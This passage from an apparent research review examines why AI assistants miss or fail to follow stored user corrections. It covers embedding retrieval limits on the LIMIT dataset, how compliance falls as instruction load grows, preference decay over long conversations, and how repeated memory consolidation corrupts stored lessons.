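Weller and colleagues then built a dataset, LIMIT, to see whether real embedding models struggle with combinations. Its 50,000 documents are short profiles of invented people, each listing fewer than 50 things the person likes. Its 1,000 queries have the form "Who likes quokkas?", and exactly two profiles answer each one. The answers all come from the same 46 profiles, paired in nearly every possible way. A smaller version of the dataset contains only those 46 profiles.

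The table gives recall in per cent. The first four systems use a single embedding per text. GTE-ModernColBERT is a multi-vector model, which keeps a separate embedding for each word or word fragment. It matches each query word with the closest word in the document and adds up the similarity scores.

| Retriever | Recall@10, 46 profiles | Recall@10, 50,000 profiles | Recall@100, 50,000 profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
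| Qwen3 Embed | 52.3 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| Gemini Embed | 72.4 | 3.5 | 10.0 |
| GritLM | 75.4 | 4.1 | 12.9 |
| Promptriever | 90.0 | 6.8 | 18.9 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 97.6 | 34.6 | 54.8 |
| BM25 | 100.0 | 90.4 | 93.6 |

The scores on the small version are weaker than they look, because picking ten of the 46 profiles at random would give a recall of about 22%.

The comparison between the two versions is the most relevant to growing stores because the queries and correct profiles are identical, and the large version only adds about 49,950 profiles that answer none of the queries. Promptriever's recall@10 falls from 90.0% on the small version to 6.8% on the large one. The combinations may play a role, but much of the failure on the full dataset seems to come from the added profiles crowding the correct ones out of the top ten.

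Weller and colleagues found that recall generally rose with embedding dimension, and they treat dimension as a fundamental limit. But when they optimised the embeddings directly, 12 dimensions were enough for the 46-profile version, on which models with up to 4,096 dimensions fail.

Several replies in 2026 argue that dimension is not the cause of the retrieval failures. S and colleagues point to an older mathematical result that 2k + 1 dimensions are always enough to separate the k relevant documents from the rest, which means five for LIMIT. But that result does not specify the margin. According to a formula in the paper by Bangachev and colleagues, the construction behind the result guarantees a margin of only about 10⁻²⁰ at LIMIT's size, which is too small to be useful in practice. Weller and colleagues make the same objection in the current version of their paper, noting that the construction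 generally needs infinite precision.

Bangachev and colleagues show that if every set of k documents must be retrievable, the best achievable margin is about 1/(2√k), or 0.16 for k = 10, however long the embeddings are. Reaching a margin of that order takes a dimension proportional to k log(n/k), where n is the number of documents in the store. Because the required dimension grows only logarithmically with n, they conclude that good retrieval doesn't require a high dimension.

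Wikum and colleagues tested the same idea on real datasets. They kept the document embeddings fixed and used the known right answers to calculate a query embedding for each question that would retrieve as many of those answers as possible. These query embeddings reached a recall of at least 95% on nearly all of 20 datasets, while the ones real models produced for the same questions rarely reached 50%. Some query embedding could therefore almost always have retrieved the documents, but the models produced the wrong one, as in the time-sheet example.

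They also prove that learning to find the right place can be hard. In an artificial task they designed, a small neural network could retrieve perfectly, but a broad class of training methods would need an exponential number of steps to get it to do better than chance. Nothing shows that retrieving corrections is such a task.

It is less clear how much training helps. Weller and colleagues trained a model on LIMIT-style data, which raised recall@10 to only 2.8%, and they infer that unfamiliar text isn't the problem. S and colleagues report a rise from about 1% to about 40% and attribute the problem to unfamiliar text. Wikum and colleagues fine-tuned a model that learned the training queries perfectly but put only 6.8% of the correct profiles in its top two for new queries. These results conflict less than they seem to because the three studies split their data differently. Weller and colleagues,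 for instance, trained only on likes that never appear in the test.

### What the remedies can fix

Longer embeddings are an unreliable fix for missed corrections. In *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval*, Killingback, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) trained models with embeddings of 32 to 28,672 dimensions. Longer embeddings kept improving results on tasks similar to the training data, with diminishing returns, but the effect was less predictable on less similar tasks, where some results got worse. Feedback on an assistant's behaviour is probably very different from the web searches in the training data.

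The evidence for multi-vector models is stronger. In the test by Wikum and colleagues, GTE-ModernColBERT retrieved 99.8% of the correct profiles for new queries after fine-tuning on LIMIT. Garg and Shiragur (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, give a theoretical reason for such gaps. They construct queries and documents for which single embeddings must be exponentially large to rank correctly, while multi-vector embeddings of moderate size are enough. S and colleagues found that fine-tuning on LIMIT-like data cut recall on MS MARCO by more than 40% for single-vector models, compared with about 1% for multi-vector models. A team that trains its retriever on corrections can therefore cause catastrophic forgetting in a system meant to avoid it.

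LIMIT overstates how well word-matching methods work, because its queries use the same words as the profiles. When Weller and colleagues replaced the liked items in the 46 profiles with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score dropped by more than 89% and Qwen3's by 39%. Hybrid search, which combines word matching with embeddings, is the natural response, since each method covers some of the other's failures. Weller and colleagues leave it to future work, so their results support it only indirectly. It also wouldn't help much with the time sheet and the party, which are far apart in both wording and embedding.

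Rewriting the query has the most direct evidence for those cases, because GUD-IR's gain came from a memory of feedback. GUD-IR needed training examples, and although a current language model could probably write a usable guess without them, the MemPrompt experiments don't show this.

A reranker takes a shortlist from a fast retriever and reads each candidate together with the request, which is slower but much more accurate. When Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 profiles and all 1,000 queries at once, it answered every query correctly. The best single-vector model put fewer than 60% of the correct profiles in its top two. For a memory of a few dozen corrections, the simplest solution may be to have a strong model read them all.

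In a larger store, a reranker can only find corrections that are already in the shortlist. Even a perfect reranker working on Promptriever's top 100 for the full LIMIT dataset would miss 81% of the correct profiles. In the toy model of crowding, by contrast, a shortlist of 50 would contain the right entry more than 99% of the time, even among a million others. Reranking therefore works well when crowding is mild, but poorly when the correction looks nothing like the request.

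Reranking can also help when a request needs two entries. LMMR's reranker scores each candidate by what it adds to a passage already chosen, so the second passage doesn't just repeat the first. With at most 400 tokens of evidence, a small model's answer score on HotpotQA was 61.5 with LMMR and 58.4 with a standard method, and LMMR used 23% less text. Most of that gain came from training the reranker, since a version trained on the same questions that could select only whole paragraphs scored 61.3.

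Another approach lets the model choose which memories to read instead of using similarity search. In *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (Gallego, 2026), the model turns feedback into general guidelines and saves them in text files with descriptive names. Before a new task, it lists the file names and opens those that look relevant. Because the model can reason about the task, it could in principle connect a time sheet with a lie to one's parents, provided the file was named after the principle.

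Gallego tested this on 12 writing tasks of mixed types, with another language model supplying the feedback. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.78 with the memory and 0.52 without it. The memory held eight files by the end, so the model never chose among more than eight names, and the comparison did not include an embedding-based retriever. The results show that the feedback was useful, but they provide very little evidence about retrieval. Gallego expects trouble once there are thousands of files, and suggests nested folders or a hybrid with semantic search. The model would also never retrieve a badly named file, since it would have no reason to open it.

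### Why a miss goes unnoticed

A retrieval miss produces no error message. The model simply answers as if nobody had ever written a correction.

The software usually can't detect when it has missed a relevant correction. When MemPrompt finds no stored question above its similarity threshold, it attaches nothing, which is right if no correction applies. But the score is also low when a relevant correction exists and the retriever fails to recognise it. Lowering the threshold would retrieve more of these missed corrections, but also more irrelevant ones.

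The person who wrote a correction may notice that it wasn't retrieved and write it again. The near-duplicate can make crowding in the store worse. In a shared memory, the next person to ask may not know that the correction exists, so they have no reason to complain.

Benchmarks can measure recall because someone has labelled the relevant documents for each query. A deployed memory has no such labels, but developers could create some by writing a few differently worded requests that should trigger each important correction, then rerunning them as the store grows. If a correction drops out of the k results, other entries have probably crowded it out. The test will find mismatches only if its requests are as varied as those of real users, which may be hard to achieve because the developer writing them already knows what the correction says.

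## How many corrections can a model be given, and obey, at once?

Putting every stored correction in the prompt would avoid retrieval misses. Madaan and colleagues compared MemPrompt with a system that did roughly this. It kept adding the latest feedback to GPT-3's prompt, up to the model's limit of 2,048 tokens (words and word fragments).

On questions about word relations, this system scored 0.80, compared with 0.98 for MemPrompt and 0.37 for GPT-3 with no memory. On unscrambling words, it scored 0.91 and MemPrompt 0.90. Its longer prompts made it about three times as expensive. It couldn't run on the ethical questions because their worked examples already took up most of the prompt.

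Both word tasks had only five kinds of request, so the latest feedback probably included a relevant clarification most of the time. The lower score on word relations therefore suggests that GPT-3 often had the right clarification in its prompt but didn't apply it.

Token limits have grown since then. In the experiments in *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash have a limit of one million tokens, nearly 500 times GPT-3's. If each correction takes 40 tokens, 25,000 would fit, far more than the roughly 2,000 facts in TeachMe's memory.

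A model still has to find the relevant text in such a long prompt. Eliav tested this with an encyclopaedia of invented places, guilds and creatures, asking for one fact at a time. All five models were almost perfect up to 64,000 tokens. At 512,000 tokens, Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 93% to 100% of the questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 5 only 67% to 87%, depending on the format of the text. Each score comes from 20 questions, asked three times. But in a test covered in the next section, padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens barely changed accuracy.

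Eliav's questions named the entity they asked about, so the model could look for a matching name. Corrections often share no words with the request, as with the false time sheet and the lie about a party. NoLiMa, an older test that Kutomanov (2026) summarises in *Instruction Capacity*, removed the words shared by the question and the passage. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of 13 models scored less than half their short-prompt scores. Newer models probably do better, but the result shows that with a full prompt, the base model still has to solve the matching problem that the retriever would otherwise handle.

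### How many rules fit in one answer?

Even after finding every relevant correction, a model has to follow them all in the same answer. The number of separate requirements is the instruction load. A few short rules can be more than a model can follow at once, even if they use almost none of the available tokens.

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, asked 20 models to write business reports containing up to 500 specified words. Even the best model included only 68% of the words when there were 500. According to Kutomanov's summary, accuracy declined in three ways:

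- reasoning models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost perfect up to a certain load, then got worse quickly;
- GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined at a steady rate;
- GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout declined exponentially, so the early additions did the most damage.

Those results are already out of date. Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI applications, repeated the test in May 2026 and published *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words when given up to 5,000, apart from one dip. DeepSeek V4 Pro left out nearly half when given 2,000, and Claude Opus 4.7 left out about half when given 5,000.

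Arize concludes that developers can now write very long instruction files. The evidence for this is weak, since it comes from an unreviewed company blog post and including a given word is about the easiest kind of instruction to follow. Arize warns that the test doesn't prove models will follow other kinds. The score is also the share of required words included, so a report that scores 99% on 5,000 words still omits 50 of them.

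A model given many rules is much less likely to follow all of them than to follow any one. If it follows each rule with probability p, and its errors are independent, it follows all n rules with probability pⁿ. At 98% per rule, a model given 10 rules follows all of them in 82% of its answers, and a model given 80 rules does so in only 20%. To follow all 80 in 90% of its answers, it would need to follow each rule 99.87% of the time.

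Eliav directly measured how often models obey every rule they are given. Each model wrote short essays with 10 to 160 rules to follow, and a program checked every rule. Five rules were always included: a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, a first word, a closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The others required or banned particular words. The table shows the percentage of essays that met every rule, based on 160 essays per figure.

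| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 160 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 5 met all of 20 rules in 75% of its essays. Even if each rule had stayed equally easy to follow, that rate would have fallen to about 56% with 40 rules (0.75²) and 32% with 80 (0.75⁴). The actual rates were 24% and 0%, so the model must also have followed individual rules less reliably as the list grew. Part of that decline may come from the task, because a short essay has to fit more required words as rules are added.

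The same model could find single facts almost perfectly in about 64,000 tokens of text, yet it usually failed when given a list of 40 short rules. Eliav's paper has not been peer reviewed, but a program did the scoring, which left little room for judgment.

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) found an even lower limit with harder rules. Vasileva gave 15 models between 1 and 12 constraints at once, drawn from 36 types, such as avoiding a letter or putting sentences in order of length. GPT-5.5 did best, but with seven or more constraints it met them all in fewer than half of its answers. Twelve of the 15 models had already fallen below half by three constraints.

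Averaged over all models, the chance of meeting any one constraint when there were k of them was close to

72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

so each extra constraint cut the rate for every constraint by about 8%. At k = 8, models met each constraint 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time. Failures on different constraints were almost independent, with an average correlation of 0.067. The main exceptions were pairs that depended on the same feature, such as the number of sentences. Even so, the average rate can't simply be raised to the eighth power, which would give less than 0.1%. The average covers strong and weak models and easy and hard constraints, and strong models with easy sets probably supplied most of the complete successes.

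### Which corrections are easiest to lose?

Claude Sonnet 5 met all 10 rules in 94% of Eliav's essays, while almost no answer in Vasileva's test met all 10 constraints. The difference is probably mostly due to the type of rule. Most of Eliav's rules were about single words, and Vasileva found that such rules held up best. Her models avoided a forbidden word 98% of the time when that was the only constraint, and 90% of the time across all the numbers of constraints tested. They almost always wrote the right number of paragraphs when that was the only constraint, but did so only 40% of the time overall.

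Vasileva found that the rules most at risk were those a model must keep track of throughout the answer. As a memory of corrections grows, "don't call our customers users" should therefore keep working longer than "keep every reply under five sentences". Older models found counting hard even with few instructions. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tested up to ten instructions at once in *When Instructions Multiply*. Given only one instruction, GPT-4o always obeyed a ban on commas but got the number of sentences right only 73% of the time.

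Many human corrections are about tone, tact or relevance. Vasileva left such rules out because no program can score them, so nobody knows whether a model can follow 40 corrections about tact as reliably as 40 about vocabulary.

Rules can also interfere with each other. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, identify growing tension and conflict between instructions as an important reason performance falls when developers add more. Vasileva found almost no interference between pairs of rules, but her software discarded combinations that could not be satisfied together, about 98% of the candidates at 12 constraints. Nobody filters people's corrections that way, so Elder and colleagues' result is probably the better guide to a real store of corrections.

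Real instructions for AI agents resemble a store of corrections more than either test does. Those in *AGENTIF* (2025) average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints, some of which apply only under certain conditions. According to Kutomanov, even the best model in that study fully followed fewer than 30% of the instructions. The models are now old, so the figure is better evidence of the task's difficulty than of how current systems perform.

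Kutomanov's own experiment is meant to measure a model's capacity without these complications. The model copies a meaningless text while replacing certain words with others, so the rules are equally simple and independent of each other. GPT-4o mini got 95% of the replacements right with up to 37 or 38 rules. When every word in the text needed replacing, that limit fell to 18 or 19. So even for one model and one kind of rule, the limit depends on how often the rules apply.

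Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 are both 2026 models, so these limits aren't confined to older systems. Comparable results for models released after July 2026 don't seem to exist yet.

### When is partial compliance enough?

A model that follows each rule 98% of the time breaks an average of 1.6 rules per answer when given 80. If the rules are style preferences, a user may not notice, and an answer that follows 78 of 80 is probably much better than one written without the memory. The average compliance rate is then the relevant measure, and it falls far more slowly than the rate of perfect answers as rules are added.

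Full compliance matters when a single mistake spoils the result. For example, a form may be unusable if one field is in the wrong format.

Other stores contain one correction that matters far more than the rest, such as a user's nut allergy. The most important measure is then how often the model follows that rule. Adding 79 trivial preferences can lower compliance with every rule, including the one about nuts. A developer could reduce that risk by leaving some of the trivial preferences out of the prompt.

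The size of the store also overstates the instruction load, because most corrections don't apply to most requests. A user might have 500 corrections on file, only four of which concern emails to clients. If the user asks for a client email and the retriever returns just those four, the load is four. If the prompt contains all 500, the model must also work out which ones apply, and AGENTIF's results on conditional rules suggest that this is hard.

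### Preferences in long conversations

A correction given early in a conversation can stop working even when it is the only one. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents PrefEval, a test with 3,000 pairs of preferences and questions. A user might say they don't like jazz and later ask what to do in New Orleans. The researchers placed up to about 100,000 tokens of unrelated conversation between the preference and the question.

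After only ten turns of conversation, or about 3,000 tokens, most of the models respected the preference in fewer than 10% of their answers. The models date from 2024, so the figures are history, but the effect of a reminder is still informative. On questions about restaurants, adding one sentence that told the model to consider the user's earlier preferences had these effects:

| Model | 10 turns, no reminder | 10 turns, reminder | 300 turns, no reminder | 300 turns, reminder |
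|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

At ten turns, Gemini 1.5 Pro could find and use the preference when reminded, but seldom did so without a reminder. At 300 turns, the reminder no longer helped Gemini, but the reasoning model o1-preview still used the preference when reminded.

Reminders also changed the kinds of mistakes models made. Some began to acknowledge the preference and then recommend something that violated it, so they had found the preference but failed to follow it. Others made up preferences or declined to answer because they lacked information about the user.

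In PrefEval, Claude 3 Sonnet followed the user's first preference more often when the conversation contained additional preferences on other topics, which seems to contradict the experiments on instruction load. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model pays more attention to all the preferences when the user states several. But the final question tested only the first preference, so the answer didn't have to satisfy the others. In PACIFIC, by contrast, accuracy fell slightly as the list of preferences grew.

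In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with newer models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They invented 100 users with 1,300 preferences and varied the conversation history from 2,000 to 142,000 tokens. Answers got worse as the history grew, and also when the researchers kept it at 142,000 tokens but put more of the unrelated conversation between the preference and the question.

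The decline was clearest in the GPT-5 models. The other models seldom followed preferences in free-form answers even with shorter histories, so their scores had less room to fall. In these tests, users revealed their preferences only through experiences they described over several sessions. Stored corrections are usually more explicit, and models in the study followed explicit preferences better.

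Models also become less likely to follow rules about an answer's form as a conversation gets longer. In SEQUOR, a test that Kutomanov summarises, compliance with a single rule fell by more than 11% over a 50-turn conversation. With several rules at once, compliance fell by more than 38%.

An alignment memory can avoid much of this problem because its software can place a correction right beside the new request, however old the correction is. In the test by Guo and colleagues, reminders, worked examples and retrieving the five most relevant turns helped the GPT-5 models about equally at 142,000 tokens, but retrieval helped most at 247,000. This is a good reason to keep corrections in a separate store even when the whole conversation would fit in the prompt.

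### How many entries should the retriever return?

Returning more entries makes it likelier that the right one is among them, but each extra entry also adds text and possibly another requirement. The best retrieval depth depends on which effect is larger, and an invented example shows how they trade off. Suppose a system has these rates at three depths:

| Entries retrieved (k) | Right correction is among them | Model obeys it when present | Both |
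|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 98% | 59% |
| 5 | 85% | 95% | 81% |
| 20 | 92% | 85% | 78% |

Here the retriever finds the most corrections at a depth of 20, but the user gets the best answers at a depth of 5.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Harness the Memory* that retrieving more entries helped with questions about long conversations but hurt on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. They varied the number of entries retrieved from 1 to 20 for the questions and from 1 to 5 for ALFWorld.

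They looked for an explanation in one model's attention, which determines how much each part of the prompt influences the next word. As the depth increased, attention shifted from the current task to the retrieved entries. The answer to a factual question is in those entries, but an agent doing a household task needs to attend to what is happening in the room.

Following a correction is probably more like the household task, because the model has to attend to both the correction and the request it applies to. U-Mem's results are consistent with this: its answers got worse when it retrieved 5 or 10 lessons. Huang and colleagues recommend that agents retrieve fewer entries and put more effort into preparing them for storage, though preparation that involves summarising has its own risks.

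The study also compared retrieval with giving the model the whole history. On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long dialogues, Qwen3-32B scored 0.669 with everything in the prompt and 0.582 with a plain embedding search. On questions from LongMemEval, it scored only 0.190 with the full history, some of which may not have fit in its context, and 0.548 with the same search. A team that tested only on LoCoMo would still have concluded that it didn't need a retriever.

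### Remedies with measured gains

Repeating the rules at the end of the prompt takes little effort and produces some of the largest gains. Kutomanov describes MMMT-IF, a test in which up to six rules about the answer's form accumulated over 20 turns of conversation. Repeating all the rules at the end raised compliance by 22.3 points on average. He also cites a 2026 study by Mittal in which repeating the instruction often restored compliance to between 90% and 100% while the model was working on another task. Repetition probably helps most when the rules are scattered through a long prompt. It is less likely to help when the model already has a short list next to the request but can't satisfy every rule on it.

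Revising answers after the model has written them helps less. Elder and colleagues found that this raised the rate of instruction following by up to 7 points with two instructions and up to 4 with ten. When Vasileva asked three models to check and revise their own answers, the share of fully compliant answers rose by 0 to 11.5 points, and the least reliable model gained the most.

She also let models try five times and counted a success if any attempt met all the constraints. That raised the success rate by 22 to 24 points at best. Independent attempts should have raised it by more than 50 points, but the models kept making the same mistakes. In practice, this method also needs a reliable way to recognise the successful attempt.

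A language model may not be reliable enough to check whether another model has followed all its instructions. According to Kutomanov, when Harada and colleagues gave models ten instructions, a language model judged 65.7% of the answers fully compliant, while a program judged only 21.3% to be. Software should therefore check whatever it can, such as length, format and banned words. It can also enforce some of these rules, which leaves the model with fewer to follow.

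Asking the model to plan before writing made no consistent difference in Vasileva's tests, but allowing longer outputs did. The number of constraints DeepSeek V4 Pro could follow in at least half of its answers rose from two to four. Some reasoning models had been reaching the output limit before they finished the answer.

No format or placement of rules reliably improves compliance across models, so developers have to test both on each model. Eliav found no reliable advantage in writing rules as headings and bullet points instead of plain text. Moving 160 rules from the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) to the user's message raised Claude Haiku's average compliance by 6.6 points and lowered Gemini Flash's by 8.7.

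*AGENTIF* recommends splitting a task into smaller ones, each with fewer instructions. For a client email, one model call could write the content under the corrections about company policy, and a second could revise it under the corrections about style. The second call could undo something the first got right, so the final text would still need checking against both sets of corrections.

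## Does summarising the memory solve the space problem?

A model can follow only so many corrections at once, so developers try to keep the memory small. They either delete entries or consolidate them, which means rewriting many entries into fewer, more general ones, usually with a language model.

*From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages in the development of memory systems. Early systems stored raw records of what an agent did, later ones corrected those records, and the newest extract general rules from groups of similar records. This consolidation is meant to save space, since the rules should be much shorter than the records, and to help the agent in new situations.

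Deletion removes one entry completely and leaves the others unchanged, whereas consolidation can damage many entries at once, and the result may still read like a sensible rule.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case in which a language model repeatedly rewrote an agent's notes in full as the agent worked through AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks in simulated apps. After 60 steps, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had scored with no notes. The paper calls this context collapse. It is a single case, and software could catch such a sudden loss by checking the length of the notes, but gradual damage is harder to notice.

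### Rewriting the memory again and again

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* is mostly about gradual damage to memories. The researchers had language models turn records of completed tasks into written lessons, then tested agents with those lessons in the prompt. In some tests, the model wrote the lessons in one pass from all the records. In others, the records arrived in a stream and the model kept updating its lessons, as a deployed assistant would.

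In WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent succeeded in 64% of its tasks with lessons from 8 examples but 20% with lessons from 128, the same as with no memory. In ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, scores peaked after about 20 steps and then declined up to step 100. On the household tasks in ALFWorld, agents using lessons from streamed updates scored 17 to 38 points lower than agents using lessons written in one pass.

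The clearest test used 19 ARC-AGI-style puzzles, in which the solver must work out from examples how one grid of coloured cells becomes another. GPT-5.4 solved all 19 without a memory. The researchers then fed the same puzzles and their correct solutions into the memory. After ten rounds of updates to the memory, GPT-5.4 solved only 10 of the 19. With lessons written in one pass, it solved 18.

Over ten repetitions, streamed updates averaged 55.8%, close to the figure from the first run, but one-pass lessons averaged only 70.0%. One-pass consolidation was still better, though by less than the first run suggested.

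The fall from 100% may also overstate the damage. On a wider set of 33 puzzles, GPT-5.4 without a memory succeeded on 58.5% of attempts, so it often solves a puzzle on one attempt and fails on another. If the researchers picked the 19 puzzles because the model had solved them in a single run, it would probably have missed some on a second try. A fairer comparison is between early and late rounds on the 33 puzzles, where accuracy fell from 55.1% after one round of consolidation to 38.5% after ten.

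Stronger models also got worse in another test, in which a coding agent could freely inspect, revise and delete its own notes. The table shows the percentage of 50 puzzles the agent solved with each of four models.

| Model | No memory | Best score | Step of best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 32 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 64 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 64 | 22 |
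| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 128 | 18 |

Each puzzle is worth two points, so GPT-5.5's best score was only one puzzle above its score without a memory. Measuring the decline from the highest of several scores exaggerates it, because the peak is partly luck. But all four models fell by at least 10 points. Claude Sonnet 5 still did better with its memory than without it, while GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended up doing worse with it.

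The decline happened because the stored lessons had become wrong. Long prompts don't explain it, since padding the prompt with unsolved puzzles from about 99,000 to 790,000 tokens lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy by only 2.2 points and GPT-5.4's by 3.6. Catastrophic forgetting isn't a good description either, because no new kind of task displaced the old ones.

### How a lesson goes wrong

The researchers found three ways in which consolidation produced bad lessons.

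The model sometimes grouped records that didn't belong together. When it had to write lessons after every batch of eight, it often merged different types of puzzle into one lesson. The model took 71 steps and 568 examples to cover all six types in its memory when it could choose which examples to keep.

Merging could also remove the conditions under which a lesson applied. In ALFWorld, lessons about putting an object somewhere misled the agent on tasks where it had to clean the object first. In ScienceWorld, a single memory updated across 15 tasks accumulated overgeneralised lessons about five times as fast as memories started fresh for each task, according to a language model that labelled the entries.

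The third problem appeared when the examples were too similar. After repeated updates on one family of puzzles, the agent could still solve the same puzzles but failed on simple variations. The lessons described those particular puzzles instead of a general method.

An invented example shows how a user's corrections could lose their conditions. Over a few weeks, a manager tells her assistant:

- "No bullet points in letters to the board."
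- "Write to Mr Hendriks in full sentences, he finds lists curt."
- "Don't use a list when you're apologising to a customer."

The system merges these three corrections into "The user prefers prose to lists". The new entry is shorter and looks reasonable, but it no longer mentions the board, Mr Hendriks or apologies. When the manager asks for a fire-drill checklist, she gets four paragraphs and complains. The next update changes the entry to "Use lists or prose as appropriate", which gives the model no guidance, so she would have to make all three corrections again.

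The merged entry would probably also match more requests than the originals did, so the retriever could return it for documents that none of the three corrections were about.

To find out which part of the updating did the damage, the researchers limited what GPT-5.4 could do and required it to write lessons from one new example at a time for 400 steps.

| What the model could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
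| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, with the old ones visible | 64.0% |
| Add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the solved examples and write no lessons | 76.6% |

According to the study, rewriting existing entries does the most damage, but the table doesn't clearly support this. Forbidding rewriting raised accuracy by 6.8 points, about the same as the standard deviation between runs of the default system. Hiding the old lessons made a bigger difference, perhaps because the model could no longer build on its earlier mistakes. That advantage disappeared when examples arrived in batches of eight. The memory also filled with duplicates and outgrew the prompt.

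Letting the model delete lessons as well as add them gave the most consistent benefit, raising accuracy at step 400 in all four settings tested.

### Keeping the original records

GPT-5.4 achieved the best result in that table with the original, unconsolidated examples in its prompt, solving 76.6% of the puzzles, compared with 38.6% without a memory. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded on 91% of tasks with the full set of past records, 75% with the best of three systems that wrote lessons, and 52% without a memory. Results on AppWorld were mixed. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74% with one system's lessons and at most 70% with records.

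Keeping the records is a strong baseline, but it doesn't solve the space problem. In the study's long-prompt tests, 400 puzzles with their solutions took up about 250,000 tokens.

A possible compromise is to let the model decide when to consolidate. According to the paper's abstract, agents with this choice were twice as accurate as agents forced to consolidate, but the ten-run averages show no such advantage. With single examples, accuracy at step 400 was 49.0% with the choice and 43.2% without it. With batches of 8 it was 39.8% and 47.8%, and with batches of 32 it was 55.4% and 59.0%. Waiting for a larger batch looks more useful, since forced consolidation was 15.8 percentage points more accurate with batches of 32 than with single examples.

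Zhang and colleagues' system, ACE, avoids full rewrites by storing lessons as separate items, each with an identifier and counts of how often it helped or did harm. A language model proposes new items, but ordinary code adds them to the list, so an update can't shrink the whole memory to a paragraph. On AppWorld, ACE raised the agent's average score from 42.4% to 59.5% without access to correct answers.

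This design doesn't guarantee lasting gains. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* tested ACE on AppWorld for 400 steps, and ACE's final score was 50 points below its peak with GPT-5.4-mini and 10 points below with Claude Sonnet 5.

*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes WikiTrace, a system that keeps both the lessons and the records. It links each lesson to an explanation of why a past attempt succeeded or failed, and to the full record of that attempt. The agent starts with the lessons and can open the record when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed attempt.

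This could prevent some of the errors that lessons cause. Lee and colleagues examined 355 cases in which an agent with a memory failed a task that it had solved three times without one. A language model traced 52% of the failures to a stored item the agent had followed. In 20% of the failures, the item itself was wrong. In others, the agent had applied a correct item to the wrong situation or misused it.

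The agent's average score over eight sets of tasks was 79.5 without a memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with WikiTrace. Lee and colleagues also measured how often it failed tasks that it usually solved without a memory. The rate was 6.5% with lessons alone and 4.5% with links to the records. Rerunning the agent without a memory gave 9.7%, so much of this kind of failure is ordinary variation between runs.

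In one Minecraft example, a lesson from a failed attempt ruled out a method that another lesson recommended. With only the lessons, the agent followed the wrong one and failed. When it also opened the record of a successful attempt, it saw that the method worked and completed the task.

WikiTrace cost only 1.17 times as much per task as using the lessons alone, but its memories were small. Each came from 38 to 54 past attempts, with at most three lessons per attempt, and all the lessons went into the prompt. Lee and colleagues leave open how an agent would find the right lessons in a memory too large for that. The agent would still have to find a lesson before it could use the links to the evidence to check it.

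### What can be deleted?

The simplest way to limit the memory's size is to reject bad entries before storing them. Xiong, Lin and colleagues tested this with three agents in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025). One agent, which answered questions about electronic health records, was 16.9% accurate with a fixed memory of 100 entries. Storing every attempt increased the memory to 2,411 entries and lowered accuracy to 13.0%. Accuracy rose to 31.4% when a language model filtered the attempts, and to 38.9% when only correct attempts were stored, which produced 1,012 entries.

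A driving agent also did worse when it stored everything and did best with the strict filter. A network-security agent showed smaller differences. Xiong and colleagues explain that agents tend to copy the outcome of similar past cases, so a stored mistake leads to more mistakes, which may then enter the memory too.

They recommend deleting entries the agent has rarely retrieved lately and those that led to poor results. Combining deletion with selective storage improved performance by an average of 10 percentage points over storing everything, but that figure doesn't show how much deletion contributed.

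Deleting rarely used entries is risky for human corrections. A warning about a nut allergy may apply only a few times a year. An entry may also have a low retrieval count because the retriever keeps failing to find it. Deleting that entry would lose it permanently, when a better retriever might have found it.

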